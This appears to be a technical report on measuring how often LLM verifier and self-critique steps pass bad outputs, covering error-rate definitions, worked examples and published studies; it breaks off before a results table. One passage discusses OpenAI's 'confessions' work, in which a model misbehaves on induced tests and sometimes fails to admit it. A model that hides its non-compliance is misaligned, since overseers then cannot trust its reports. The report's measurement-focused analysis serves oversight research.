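# Estimating how often self-critique and verifier steps in language model pipelines miss bad outputs

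## Generators, checkers and the two ways a check can fail

Large language models sometimes produce wrong text, code or answers, so many systems check outputs before they reach a user or a live service. The model that produces an output is the *generator*, and the step that passes or rejects it is the *checker*, which can be a second model call or an ordinary program. A checker can fail by rejecting a good output, in which case someone complains, or by passing a bad one, which nobody notices unless it causes trouble later. Its *false-negative rate* is the share of bad outputs that it passes. Estimating this rate takes some care because an ordinary pipeline keeps no record of which passed outputs were bad.

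### From draft to release

Code review is one example. A programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code) to fix a bug, and the agent writes a change. A second model call receives the change and the bug description, reads the surrounding code, perhaps runs a few tests, and returns pass or fail. If the change passes, it goes into the project.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted 248,641 proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub that AI products had both written and reviewed between January 2024 and April 2026. That is 8.8% of the agent-written changes they could identify, so this is still a minority practice in public code, judging by visible signatures. It is routine inside some companies. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*,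 report that an automatic reviewer checks every proposed code change within OpenAI, and that the same underlying model both generates and reviews code.

Pipelines differ most in what they do after the checker rejects a draft. In some, the generator receives the checker's objection and revises the draft. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) describes this arrangement as relatively common, but points out that the objection may itself be mistaken. The revising model then has to decide whether the draft or the objection is right, and if it acts on a wrong objection, it can spoil a good draft.

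Another option is to discard the draft and regenerate until an output passes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran this loop with a limit of ten attempts per problem and kept the last attempt if the checker had accepted none. Deployed tools have similar limits. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, describes a script that stops the agent from finishing until a check passes, but Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks. A pipeline can therefore release an output that its checker rejected. This is a failure of the pipeline, but it should not be counted as a missed error, because the checker rejected the output.

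The last option is to escalate to a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that sends each code change through eligibility rules, a risk score, a model reviewer and a set of program checks. The model reviewer accepts a change only if it reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and finds no risk signal. Changes that fail at any stage go to human review. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them when the paper appeared.

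Real designs mix these options. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sketches, but does not implement, a loop for memos that a model writes from source documents. A checker compares each claim with the sources, the generator revises any claim that the sources refute or leave unsupported, and the checker looks again. The memo goes out once no claim remains refuted. If refuted claims remain when the loop reaches its limit, the memo goes to a human.

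### What does the checking

The cheapest checker is the generator itself. In *self-critique*, a model judges its own output, either in the same context or in a fresh one. A model's context is the text it works from at a given moment, including the user's request, the earlier conversation and its own intermediate reasoning. In the same context, the model reviews its draft with all of this in view, including its reasons for writing the draft as it did. In a fresh context, it starts with only the draft, or the draft and the original request.

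*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) names two properties of a review that can vary. A review has *context independence* if the reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the output, and *model independence* if the reviewer is a different model. Song warns that a different model may still have similar training data and make similar errors.

Anthropic recommends reviewing in a fresh context, where the reviewer sees only the change and the criteria, so that the reasoning behind the change cannot influence the verdict. The evidence that this helps is limited. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) first reported that a fresh session beat a single review in the original session, but Song then found one run whose records could not count as genuine model output. Without that run, the difference is no longer statistically significant, although a fresh session still did better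 than a second review in the original session.

A checker's error rate also depends on what else is in its context. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to check mathematical solutions. When the context already contained an exchange in which the same model had checked and repaired another solution, the models flagged fewer correct solutions as wrong than when it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. This held for every model and every wording of the instructions. The models had become more lenient, with no detectable improvement in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. An error rate therefore describes a checker with particular instructions and context, and changing either can change the same model's error rate.

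A *separate verifier model* is a different model from the generator. Lu and colleagues divide these verifiers into those from the generator's own family (larger or smaller versions of the same model line) and those from another family. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted 208,145 GitHub changes in which the same product wrote and reviewed the code. This is not a count of self-critique, because one product can run several models and two products can share one.

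The checker may also be a program. A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a formally written proof follows from the rules of logic. Programs are easy to rerun, and a fluent explanation doesn't change their results, but they check only what someone wrote them to check. A test suite misses bugs that none of its tests trigger, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof even if the theorem it proves isn't the one intended.

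Even comparing a number with an answer key can produce errors. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four programs that grade mathematical answers this way. One accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. Another accepted a correct expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it.

### Good or bad, passed or rejected

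Finding out whether a checker erred requires a separate judgement of the output, called a *reference standard*. In experiments this is often an answer key or a list of errors the researchers planted, but it can also be an expert's verdict or a stricter test. A live pipeline has no reference standard. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) includes this limitation in its formal definition of such a loop. In each round the generator proposes a candidate and the verifier returns a score and feedback, while the true label stays unobserved.

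Reference standards have faults too. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked models to review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, but 60 failed the harder set of tests used as the reference standard. With the help of language models, the researchers then rechecked every label against written rules and changed eleven. Eight "wrong" changes became correct, seven of them because the harder test required a detail, such as the name of a helper function, that the bug report never asked for. Three "correct" changes became wrong. For 32 of the 55 changes then labelled wrong, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. A *bad output* is therefore bad relative to a stated standard, and changing that standard changes the measured error rates.

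Once a standard is in place, each output falls into one of four cells.

| | Checker passes the output | Checker rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Good output** | correct pass | false alarm |
| **Bad output** | missed error | correct rejection |

A *false alarm* wastes a model call, a repair or some of an expert's time, while a *missed error* lets a bad output leave the pipeline. It is always possible to reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other, and a checker that rejects everything misses no errors. In *VerifierBench* (2026), language models write the checking programs. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs in each condition rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, so they would look perfect if judged only by missed errors.

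Designers can choose a less extreme trade between missed errors and false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let OpenAI's code reviewer catch somewhat fewer bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. The wording of the request can instead increase false alarms. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work.

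The table also leaves out checkers that return no verdict because they crash, run out of time or produce something unreadable. Researchers score these cases differently. Shen and colleagues count an unreadable review as a failure to accept, while Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, count it as half an acceptance and half a rejection. Song found that the original scoring had treated fourteen failed review sessions as reviews with no findings, which counted every planted error in those files as missed, and removed those sessions. For a live pipeline, it is sensible to score a missing verdict by what the system does next, so a crash counts as a pass if the system then releases the output.

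### Two opposite meanings of "false negative"

The usual statistical names for the two mistakes, false positive and false negative, come from testing, where "positive" means that the test detected its target. A checker's target can be either defects or correct answers. A bad output that passes is therefore a false negative if "positive" means *defect found*, but a false positive if it means *judged correct*.

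Both conventions are in current use, sometimes in neighbouring fields. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models for economic theory, uses the defect-found convention. It calls a flaw that the verifier misses a false negative, and considers this the more dangerous kind of error. *The End of Code Review* (2026) also uses the term for a model that silently approves a faulty change. Lu and colleagues use the opposite convention. Their false-positive rate is the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, and their false-negative rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects.

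*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets as its goal a verifier with the highest possible true-negative rate, subject to a false-negative rate below some small tolerance. A false negative here is a valid proof that the verifier rejects, though a software engineer might well take it to mean a missed error. The true-negative rate is the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects, so raising it reduces the share of errors missed.

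| Source | Missed error | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Song, *Cross-Context Review* | false negative | false positive |
| *Theorist Toolbox* | false negative | false positive |
| Lu and colleagues | false positive | false negative |
| Xin | false positive | false negative |
| Shen and colleagues | false success | false alarm |

(Song's experiment counts individual planted errors within a document, so a "false positive" there is a spurious finding and need not mean that the reviewer rejected a whole good document.)

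Plainer terms such as "false accept" avoid the inversion but are still somewhat ambiguous. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical treatment of stacked checks, defines the false-accept rate as the probability that a checker accepts an output, given that the output is wrong. *KernelAudit* (2026), which tests validators for model-written graphics-chip code, calls that quantity the miss rate and uses "false-accept rate" for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The two rates can differ widely.

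From here on, "positive" means that the checker found a defect. The *false-negative rate* is the share of bad outputs that the checker passes, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it rejects, and the *residual error rate* is the share of passed outputs that are bad. This report uses these terms even where a cited paper uses different ones, so a false-positive rate from Lu and colleagues appears here as a false-negative rate. Where a paper gives only a true-negative rate and uses "positive" to mean judged correct, as Zhou and colleagues do, the false-negative rate is one minus that number.

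### Samples and confidence intervals

Applying a reference standard to every output usually takes too much time or money; otherwise, it could replace the checker. An *audit* applies the standard to a sample instead. In a *random sample*, outputs are selected by chance, each with a known probability. This keeps the sample from filling up with outputs that looked suspicious or drew complaints.

A sample still gives a slightly different answer from the whole, by chance. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the sample's answer that allows for this. If we drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. Larger samples give narrower ranges, but halving the width takes roughly four times as many cases. In Xin's audit, one grading program rejected 35.1% of 404 correct answers of one type, with an interval from 30.7% to 39.9%. Another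 program rejected 50.0% of 15,704 correct answers of another type, with an interval from 49.2% to 50.8%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the reference standard mislabels outputs, or if the sample comes from the wrong population, the interval can be very narrow and still miss the true value. Xin made the test cases by rewriting known answers, for instance by adding spaces and full stops, and real models do not produce such variants at the same rates. An operator therefore cannot use the intervals, however narrow, to determine how many correct answers the same program would reject in daily use.

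## What a false-negative rate measures

The false-negative rate is the probability that the checker passes an output given that the output is bad, so its denominator includes only bad outputs. It is easy to confuse with the checker's overall accuracy, the residual error rate, and the share of all outputs that are bad and pass. All four come from the same counts, but they can differ by a factor of ten.

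### One set of counts, four rates

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. The checker rejects 600 of the bad outputs and 450 of the good ones.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| **Bad** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 8,950 | 1,050 | 10,000 |

Of the 10,000 outputs, 1,000 are bad and 8,950 pass, including 400 of the bad ones. The false-negative rate is the share of bad outputs that pass, which is 400 of 1,000, or 40%. The *joint probability* that an output is bad and passes is 400 of 10,000, or 4%. The residual error rate is the share of passed outputs that are bad, which is 400 of 8,950, or about 4.5%.

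Overall accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here 9,150 out of 10,000, or 91.5%. That is only 1.5 percentage points higher than the score of a checker that passed everything and missed every error. The opposite problem arises when good outputs are rare. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that on hard research problems a checker can reach high accuracy by rejecting every candidate.

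Let *b* be the share of outputs that are bad, *m* the false-negative rate and *a* the false-alarm rate (here 450/9,000, or 5%). Then:

$$\text{joint probability} = bm$$

$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)(1-a)}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - bm - (1-b)a$$

The residual error rate is simpler to express as odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is bad are *b* to (1 − *b*), or 1 to 9 in the example. A pass multiplies these odds by *m*/(1 − *a*), which is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. A pass therefore lowers the odds that an output is bad only if the checker passes bad outputs less often than good ones.

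The same checker can look very different behind different generators. Here *m* stays at 40% and *a* at 5%, and only the share of bad outputs changes:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Joint probability | Residual error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 29.6% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 39.6% | 97.7% | 60.4% |

A low residual error rate may thus reflect a good generator more than a good checker. In the last row, an expert would have to read about 43 passed outputs to find a good one, although the checker is no worse than before.

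Calculating the false-negative rate from the residual error rate requires knowing how many of the rejected outputs were bad. A checker that missed 400 bad outputs has a false-negative rate of 40% if it caught 600 others, but 80% if it caught only 100.

### Regenerating until an output passes

Retrying after a rejection does not change the residual error rate if every attempt has the same chance of being bad and the checker's error rates stay the same.

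To see why, let *s* be the chance that an attempt passes, which is 0.895 in the example. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt *k* and is bad is (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>*bm*. Summing over all *k* gives *bm*/*s*, which is the residual error rate of a single check. Retrying makes it more likely that some output passes, but doesn't reduce the share of passed outputs that are bad.

Users receive more bad outputs because every request now ends with an output. Out of 10,000 requests, about 447 return a bad output, compared with 400 when the pipeline withheld rejected outputs.

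Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the matching formula for a limited number of attempts. If *g* is the chance that an attempt is good and passes, the chance of releasing a good output within *N* attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{g}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

where releasing nothing counts as a failure. In the example this is 85.5% for one attempt and 94.5% for two, and it can never exceed 95.5%. That ceiling is the checker's *precision*, the share of passed outputs that are good, or one minus the residual error rate.

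The assumption of identical attempts matters a lot. Suppose the generator always fails on 1,000 of the requests and always succeeds on the other 9,000. The first round of checking gives the same results as before, but each retry on one of the 1,000 produces another bad output, which again has a 40% chance of passing. The residual error rate is 6.7% after one retry and reaches 10% with unlimited retries, the same as with no checker.

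Real generators are somewhere in between. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average, but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Retrying those 44 mostly gives the checker more chances to pass a wrong answer.

### Verifier gain

In their study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues summarise the benefit of a checker as *verifier gain*, the checker's precision minus the generator's accuracy. In the example, this is 95.5% minus 90%, or 5.5 percentage points, which equals the drop in the share of bad outputs from 10% before checking to 4.5% among the outputs the checker accepts.

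One round of checking against known answers is enough to calculate the expected gain from regenerating until an output passes. Lu and colleagues compared this calculated gain with the actual improvement for 144 generator-checker pairs. The two matched much more closely with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the calculation assumes unlimited retries.

Verifier gain is useful for choosing a checker for a particular generator, but it is a poor way to compare checkers across generators because it depends on the share of outputs that are bad. With the example's error rates, the gain is 1.1 points when 2% of outputs are bad, 20.4 points when 50% are, and 1.3 points when 99% are.

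It also leaves out the extra attempts that false alarms cause. A checker with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of about 76% has the same ratio *m*/(1 − *a*), and therefore the same gain, as the checker in the example. But because it rejects so many good outputs, the pipeline needs about 4.5 attempts per release, compared with 1.1 with the other checker.

### What "4.4% false negatives" means for confessions

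OpenAI's work on *confessions* shows how much the denominator matters. A confession is a self-critique in which the model, after answering and in the same context, lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied and reports whether it satisfied each one. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to confess, rewarding each confession only for its honesty. On tests designed to induce misbehaviour, the average probability of "false negatives" was 4.4%.

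OpenAI defines false negatives as cases where the model did not comply with its instructions and then did not confess. The 4.4% rate is a joint probability, like the 4% in the example, because its denominator includes cases where the model complied and had nothing to confess. It does not mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its misbehaviour.

Dividing 4.4% by the share of cases in which the model misbehaved would give the false-negative rate. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of those. If it misbehaved in a tenth of all cases, the rate would be 44%.

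The overall false-negative rate for several tests depends on how their results are combined. Suppose that in one test the model misbehaves 1% of the time and never confesses, while in another of the same size it misbehaves 50% of the time and fails to confess in 10% of those cases. The average joint probability of misbehaving and not confessing is 3%. The average of the two false-negative rates is 55%, but pooling the cases gives about 12%. A report should therefore give the counts for each test.

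OpenAI also reports a conditional figure from a separate experiment in which it deliberately trained the model against a weak judge. By the end of training, the model confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had not complied, a false-negative rate near zero. But Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the tasks in this experiment set word counts for each sentence, and that admitting to a wrong count is easy. We can't infer the false-negative rate for other kinds of misbehaviour from this result.

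### Cases that are hard to count

Barak and colleagues found that some confessions were neither clear admissions nor clear denials, and used five categories to classify them. These included confessions that mentioned the behaviour without calling it a failure and confessions that expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened. Checkers in general produce ambiguous outputs like these, and the rule for counting them can change the false-negative rate more than switching models would.

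If one defect is enough to make an output bad, a checker that finds any of them has correctly rejected the output. Nie and colleagues use this rule, with a checker that scores a solution by its most serious proposed error. The false-negative rate per defect can be much higher than the rate per output. If each bad output has three defects and the checker has an independent 30% chance of noticing each one, it misses 70% of the defects but only 34% of the outputs. The rate per output is the right one to use if the pipeline discards rejected drafts. If the generator repairs only the defects the checker reports, the others remain in the next draft, so the rate per defect matters too.

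A verifier can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason, which Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) call a "lucky catch" in *When Verification Fails*. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, check its own answers to 198 difficult science questions, and a stronger model judged whether each objection identified the actual mistake. Of the 129 wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini passed 54, rejected 19 for the right reason and rejected 56 for a wrong one. Its false-negative rate is 42% if any rejection counts as a catch, and 85% if only a rejection with a correct explanation does.

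The verifier's reason for rejecting a draft makes no difference if the pipeline discards the draft, but a reviser that acts on a wrong objection may leave the real error in place. It is therefore best to define the false-negative rate by the verdict alone and to report separately how many catches had a correct explanation.

**A caught error that revision fails to fix.** The simplest approach is to treat the revised draft as a new output. The first verdict counts as a correct rejection, and passing the revised draft with the error still in it counts as a miss. Suppose the generator in the example repairs 400 of the 600 bad drafts that the checker caught, and leaves the 450 good drafts good. If the checker's error rates have not changed, it passes 80 of the 200 drafts that are still bad. Its false-negative rate across both rounds is still 40%, with 480 misses out of 1,200 bad drafts. The residual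 error rate after this round is about 4.9%, slightly higher than if the pipeline had withheld the rejected drafts.

The pipeline in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) guards against this by rechecking every revision. It accepts a mathematical proof only after the proof passes verification five times in a row, and rejects a solution if critical errors or major gaps persist.

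A checker's false-negative rate depends on what the pipeline does with outputs that get no clear verdict. For example, a checker might reject 500 of 1,000 bad outputs, pass 300 and return no clear verdict on 200. If the pipeline holds the unclear ones for a person to review, the false-negative rate is 30%. If it releases them, the rate is 50%. Leaving them out of the calculation gives 37.5%, which is not the rate for either pipeline.

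Researchers often leave missing verdicts out of the rate. Lu and colleagues discard responses with no readable verdict, and Xin calculates rates only over the verdicts that a grading program returned. If a program returned none, Xin writes "n/a", because a zero would look like a perfect score. Excluding missing verdicts is fine for comparing programs, but an operator also needs to know how many are missing.

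Sometimes "cannot tell" is itself a criticism of the output. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) allows a critic to object that an answer leaves out too much to be verified with reasonable effort. If the standard requires a checkable answer, such an output is bad even if its conclusion is true.

Whether a verifier has missed an error can depend on what the task requires. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), researchers read 17 solutions on which their own verifier and GPT-5.4 had disagreed, and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 13. In ten of those 13, the verifier had accepted a proof that omitted an important step. Most of the ten followed an approach that could plausibly have led to a complete proof. These count as missed errors if the task is to write a complete proof, but perhaps not if it is to sketch one.

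*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) counts a mathematical solution as correct only if every step is correct, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a bad output even if it matches the answer key. Nie and colleagues' checker separates errors that invalidate a solution from minor ones. They note that an error acceptable in a proof sketch could cause an accident in production.

When reasonable people disagree about the standard, calculating the rate under each version is better than settling every case by majority vote. Some cases have no answer under any version. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* treats an ill-posed question as a separate kind of failure. An evaluator can sensibly remove such questions and report how many there were.

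### A stricter threshold or a better checker

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study human perception, offers a way to tell whether a verifier has become better at distinguishing good outputs from bad or has only traded missed errors against false alarms.

Imagine that the checker gives each output a suspicion score and rejects everything above a threshold. Bad outputs get higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If both groups have a normal distribution with the same spread, then

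$$d' = z(1-m) - z(a), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(1-m) + z(a)\right]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A higher *c* means a more lenient checker. In the running example, *d′* is about 1.90 and *c* about 0.70. The rows below keep *d′* at 1.90 and move only the threshold:

| Criterion *c* | False-negative rate | False-alarm rate | Residual error rate | Accuracy |
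|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40% | 5% | 4.5% | 91.5% |
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 2.2% | 83% |
| −0.50 | 7% | 33% | 1.2% | 70% |

The false-negative rate falls from 40% to 7%, although the checker is no better at telling good outputs from bad ones. It catches 326 more errors but also raises 2,490 more false alarms. A checker with a *d′* of 2.5 could instead lower the false-negative rate to about 20% while keeping the false-alarm rate at 5%.

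Liu and colleagues' self-check experiment shows the trade-off between false negatives and false alarms in real data. They repeated it with a stricter instruction, which told GPT-4o-mini to accept an answer only if every part of it had support. By their counts, the false-negative rate fell from 42% to 32%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 38% to 43%. *d′* rose from about 0.5 to 0.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance with 198 questions.

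A similar pattern appeared when models compared scientific claims with clinical trial reports, tables and charts. Five instructions, from permissive to strict, moved Gemini 3.0 Flash along a single curve of missed errors against false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the same curve, so it had seemed the more careful checker mostly because its default threshold was stricter.

Some settings, such as *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, can change both the threshold and the sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found this by varying the temperature of three models in 168,000 trials on factual questions. Only measurement can show whether a change in the pipeline has affected the threshold, the sensitivity, or both.

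Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured how the criterion and *d′* changed when models became more lenient after an audit-and-repair exchange. The criterion rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the rise remained statistically significant in 13 of them after correction for multiple tests. The change in *d′* was not significant in any combination. Sensitivity may still have changed, because the test for *d′* was only half as precise as the test for the criterion, and most of the estimated changes in *d′* were slightly positive.

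With Mazaheri and Mazaheri's main wording, the false-negative rates rose from 9.2% to 9.5%, from 9.9% to 11.5% and from 3.1% to 4.3%, while the false-alarm rates fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 percentage points. They consider this an overall improvement because the average of the two error rates fell. They also read 50 false alarms by Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest drop, and judged 41 wrong and eight defensible under a stricter reading.

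Whether the change is good for an operator depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Ministral had been rejecting 69% of correct solutions, so it had plenty of room to become more lenient. But if one output in ten were bad, its new error rates would raise the residual error rate from 1.1% to about 1.3%. The effect may also go in a different direction in other models. Two others had failed an initial test of whether they responded to such framing, and in one of them the prior exchange slightly increased false alarms.

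A threshold can also become wrong when the generator changes, even if the checker stays the same. Iyengar tested 19 *reward models*, which score answers numerically, on mathematics answers from a weaker and a stronger generator. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger generator's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the pattern disappeared, with only nine of the 19 still passing the stronger generator's wrong answers more often. The stronger generator's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. This correction isn't possible with a test suite that returns only pass or fail, because it has no threshold to adjust.

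The fairest way to compare two checkers is therefore to hold the false-alarm rate fixed. Nie and colleagues did this with solutions to Putnam mathematics competition problems, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. A vote over 16 verdicts from the model gpt-oss-120b missed 61.6% of the invalid solutions. A method that used the same model to propose specific errors and then judge each one separately missed 29.6%. A stricter threshold alone cannot explain that difference. Both miss rates would probably be somewhat higher on new solutions, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure the rates.

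## How often checkers pass bad outputs

Published false-negative rates for language model checkers range from about 5% to about 90%. Most come from mathematics, where experimenters can use an answer key to identify bad outputs. Much of the spread reflects differences in what the checkers were checking. In one experiment, changing only the generator shifted a checker's rate by 51 percentage points.

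### Hiding the answer from the checker

In the usual design, a generator solves a set of problems, and a program labels each solution good or bad by comparing its final answer with an answer key. The checker receives the problem and the solution but not the key, and passes or rejects the solution. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) call this design a wind tunnel in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. The checker works under the same conditions as in a live pipeline, where there is no key, but the experimenter can still count its mistakes.

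A checker with the answer key only has to compare two answers, which is much easier than judging an answer without the key. Many published rates come from checkers that have the key, so they are a poor guide to a pipeline that has none.

The blinded design suits problems with a short final answer, which are also the problems where a model checker is least needed. Rajput and colleagues did not test long-form claims or code quality, which they note would require a reference standard that takes more work to produce. The design also counts a solution as good if it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Only bad outputs count toward the rate, so a fairly large test can leave a small sample. With 300 problems per generator, Rajput and colleagues had between about 70 and 170 wrong answers.

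### Errors from stronger generators

Rajput and colleagues published their measurements in August 2026, using somewhat older models. They kept the checker fixed at GPT-4o-mini and varied the generator across six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, on grade-school word problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. The false-negative rate was 12% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters (95% interval 8% to 17%) and 55% for the one with 14 billion (44% to 66%). The three largest models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, had intervals that overlapped between about 35% and 65%, so the rate seems to rise and then level off. (The paper's abstract attaches the 55% to the 32-billion model, but its results section gives 14 billion.)

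Some of this rise could come from labeling errors. Answers were graded by exact match with the key, which marked 67 of the 32-billion-parameter model's 300 answers (22%) as wrong. That is a high share for a model of this size on grade-school arithmetic. If 30 of the 67 were right answers in an unexpected format, and the checker passed them all, a true false-negative rate of 20% would appear as 56%. This distortion affects small generators less because most of their answers marked wrong really are wrong.

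However, a larger 2025 experiment with more careful labels found the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, each as both generator and checker, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. When the first program could not match an answer to the key, they tried other matching programs and then two language models. To compare generators on equal terms, they kept only the problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and gave each checker one wrong solution per problem from each generator.

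In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B passed 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same model family as this checker, which may explain part of the gap, but in all three subjects nearly all the checkers missed a larger share of errors as the generators got stronger.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to strong generators making coherent mistakes. A strong generator might overlook a case early on but reason correctly from there, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong. Weak generators contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never reach an answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for these surface errors and found them less often in those from stronger generators. A model judge's counts may be inaccurate, but the trend fits the explanation.

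The effect can cancel much of the benefit of a better generator. Suppose a pipeline with Qwen2.5-72B as its checker switches from a generator that is wrong 30% of the time to one that is wrong 12% of the time. If the two measured rates apply, bad outputs that pass the check rise from 9.6% to 10.0% of all outputs. The upgrade is still worthwhile because many more good outputs pass too, but it does not reduce the number of bad outputs that users receive.

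Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version of this with GPT-4o as the checker. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B before checking, but only 2.5 points higher among the solutions that GPT-4o accepted.

### Stronger checkers and harder problems

A stronger checker can pass far fewer wrong answers. Rajput and colleagues kept the generator fixed at Qwen2.5-7B, which got 78 of 200 harder problems wrong from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. GPT-4o-mini passed 42% of the wrong answers (32% to 53%), GPT-4.1 passed 5% (2% to 12%) and GPT-5-mini passed 9% (4% to 17%). The sample is too small to show whether GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini differ.

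GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers (39% to 53%), although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that it catches more errors by rejecting too many answers. Their pipeline sends each rejected answer to an expensive model, so they argue that a strong checker cancels the savings from using a cheap generator.

The counts suggest a milder conclusion. Of GPT-4.1's 92 rejections, about 74 were wrong answers and 18 were right ones, so it rejected about 15% of all the right answers. A perfect checker would still have rejected 78 answers, so most of the rejections come from the generator's own errors. GPT-4.1 is also better than GPT-4o-mini at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter. Its *d′* is about 2.7, and GPT-4o-mini could match that only if it rejected fewer than 1% of the right answers.

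Zhou and colleagues also found that models that solve more problems tend to be better checkers. They measured checking by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good outputs passed and the share of bad outputs rejected. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On the easiest problems, models that could solve nearly everything still differed by about 0.1 in balanced accuracy, so a model that can solve a problem may still miss a mistake in another answer to it.

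Zhou and colleagues found that checkers did not consistently miss more errors on harder problems. Difficulty mainly increased false alarms. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, quote figures from the study in which false alarms rose from 0.6% of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% in the hardest.

This seems to happen because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In the hard group, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake in its own working. On multiple-choice questions, this can make a checker worse than a coin toss. Suppose there are three options and the checker always settles on a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, because none matches its own. If the generator's wrong answers split evenly between the two wrong options, half of them match the checker's choice and pass. The false-alarm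 rate is then 100% and the false-negative rate is 50%. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason some checkers did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions.

They also tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the other checkers, these missed fewer errors on easier problems. But they too missed more errors when the solutions came from stronger generators.

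### Olympiad proofs, marked step by step

The best evidence on frontier models comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025), which uses 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, with three rounds of review after the first marking. Marking each step avoids the main weakness of an answer key, which passes a faulty argument if its conclusion is right.

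The experts marked 780 steps as incorrect, including steps that were not properly justified or that relied on an earlier error. A solution counted as good only if every step was correct, which left 42 good solutions and 158 flawed ones.

The researchers tested 29 checkers, and these are the results for nine of them:

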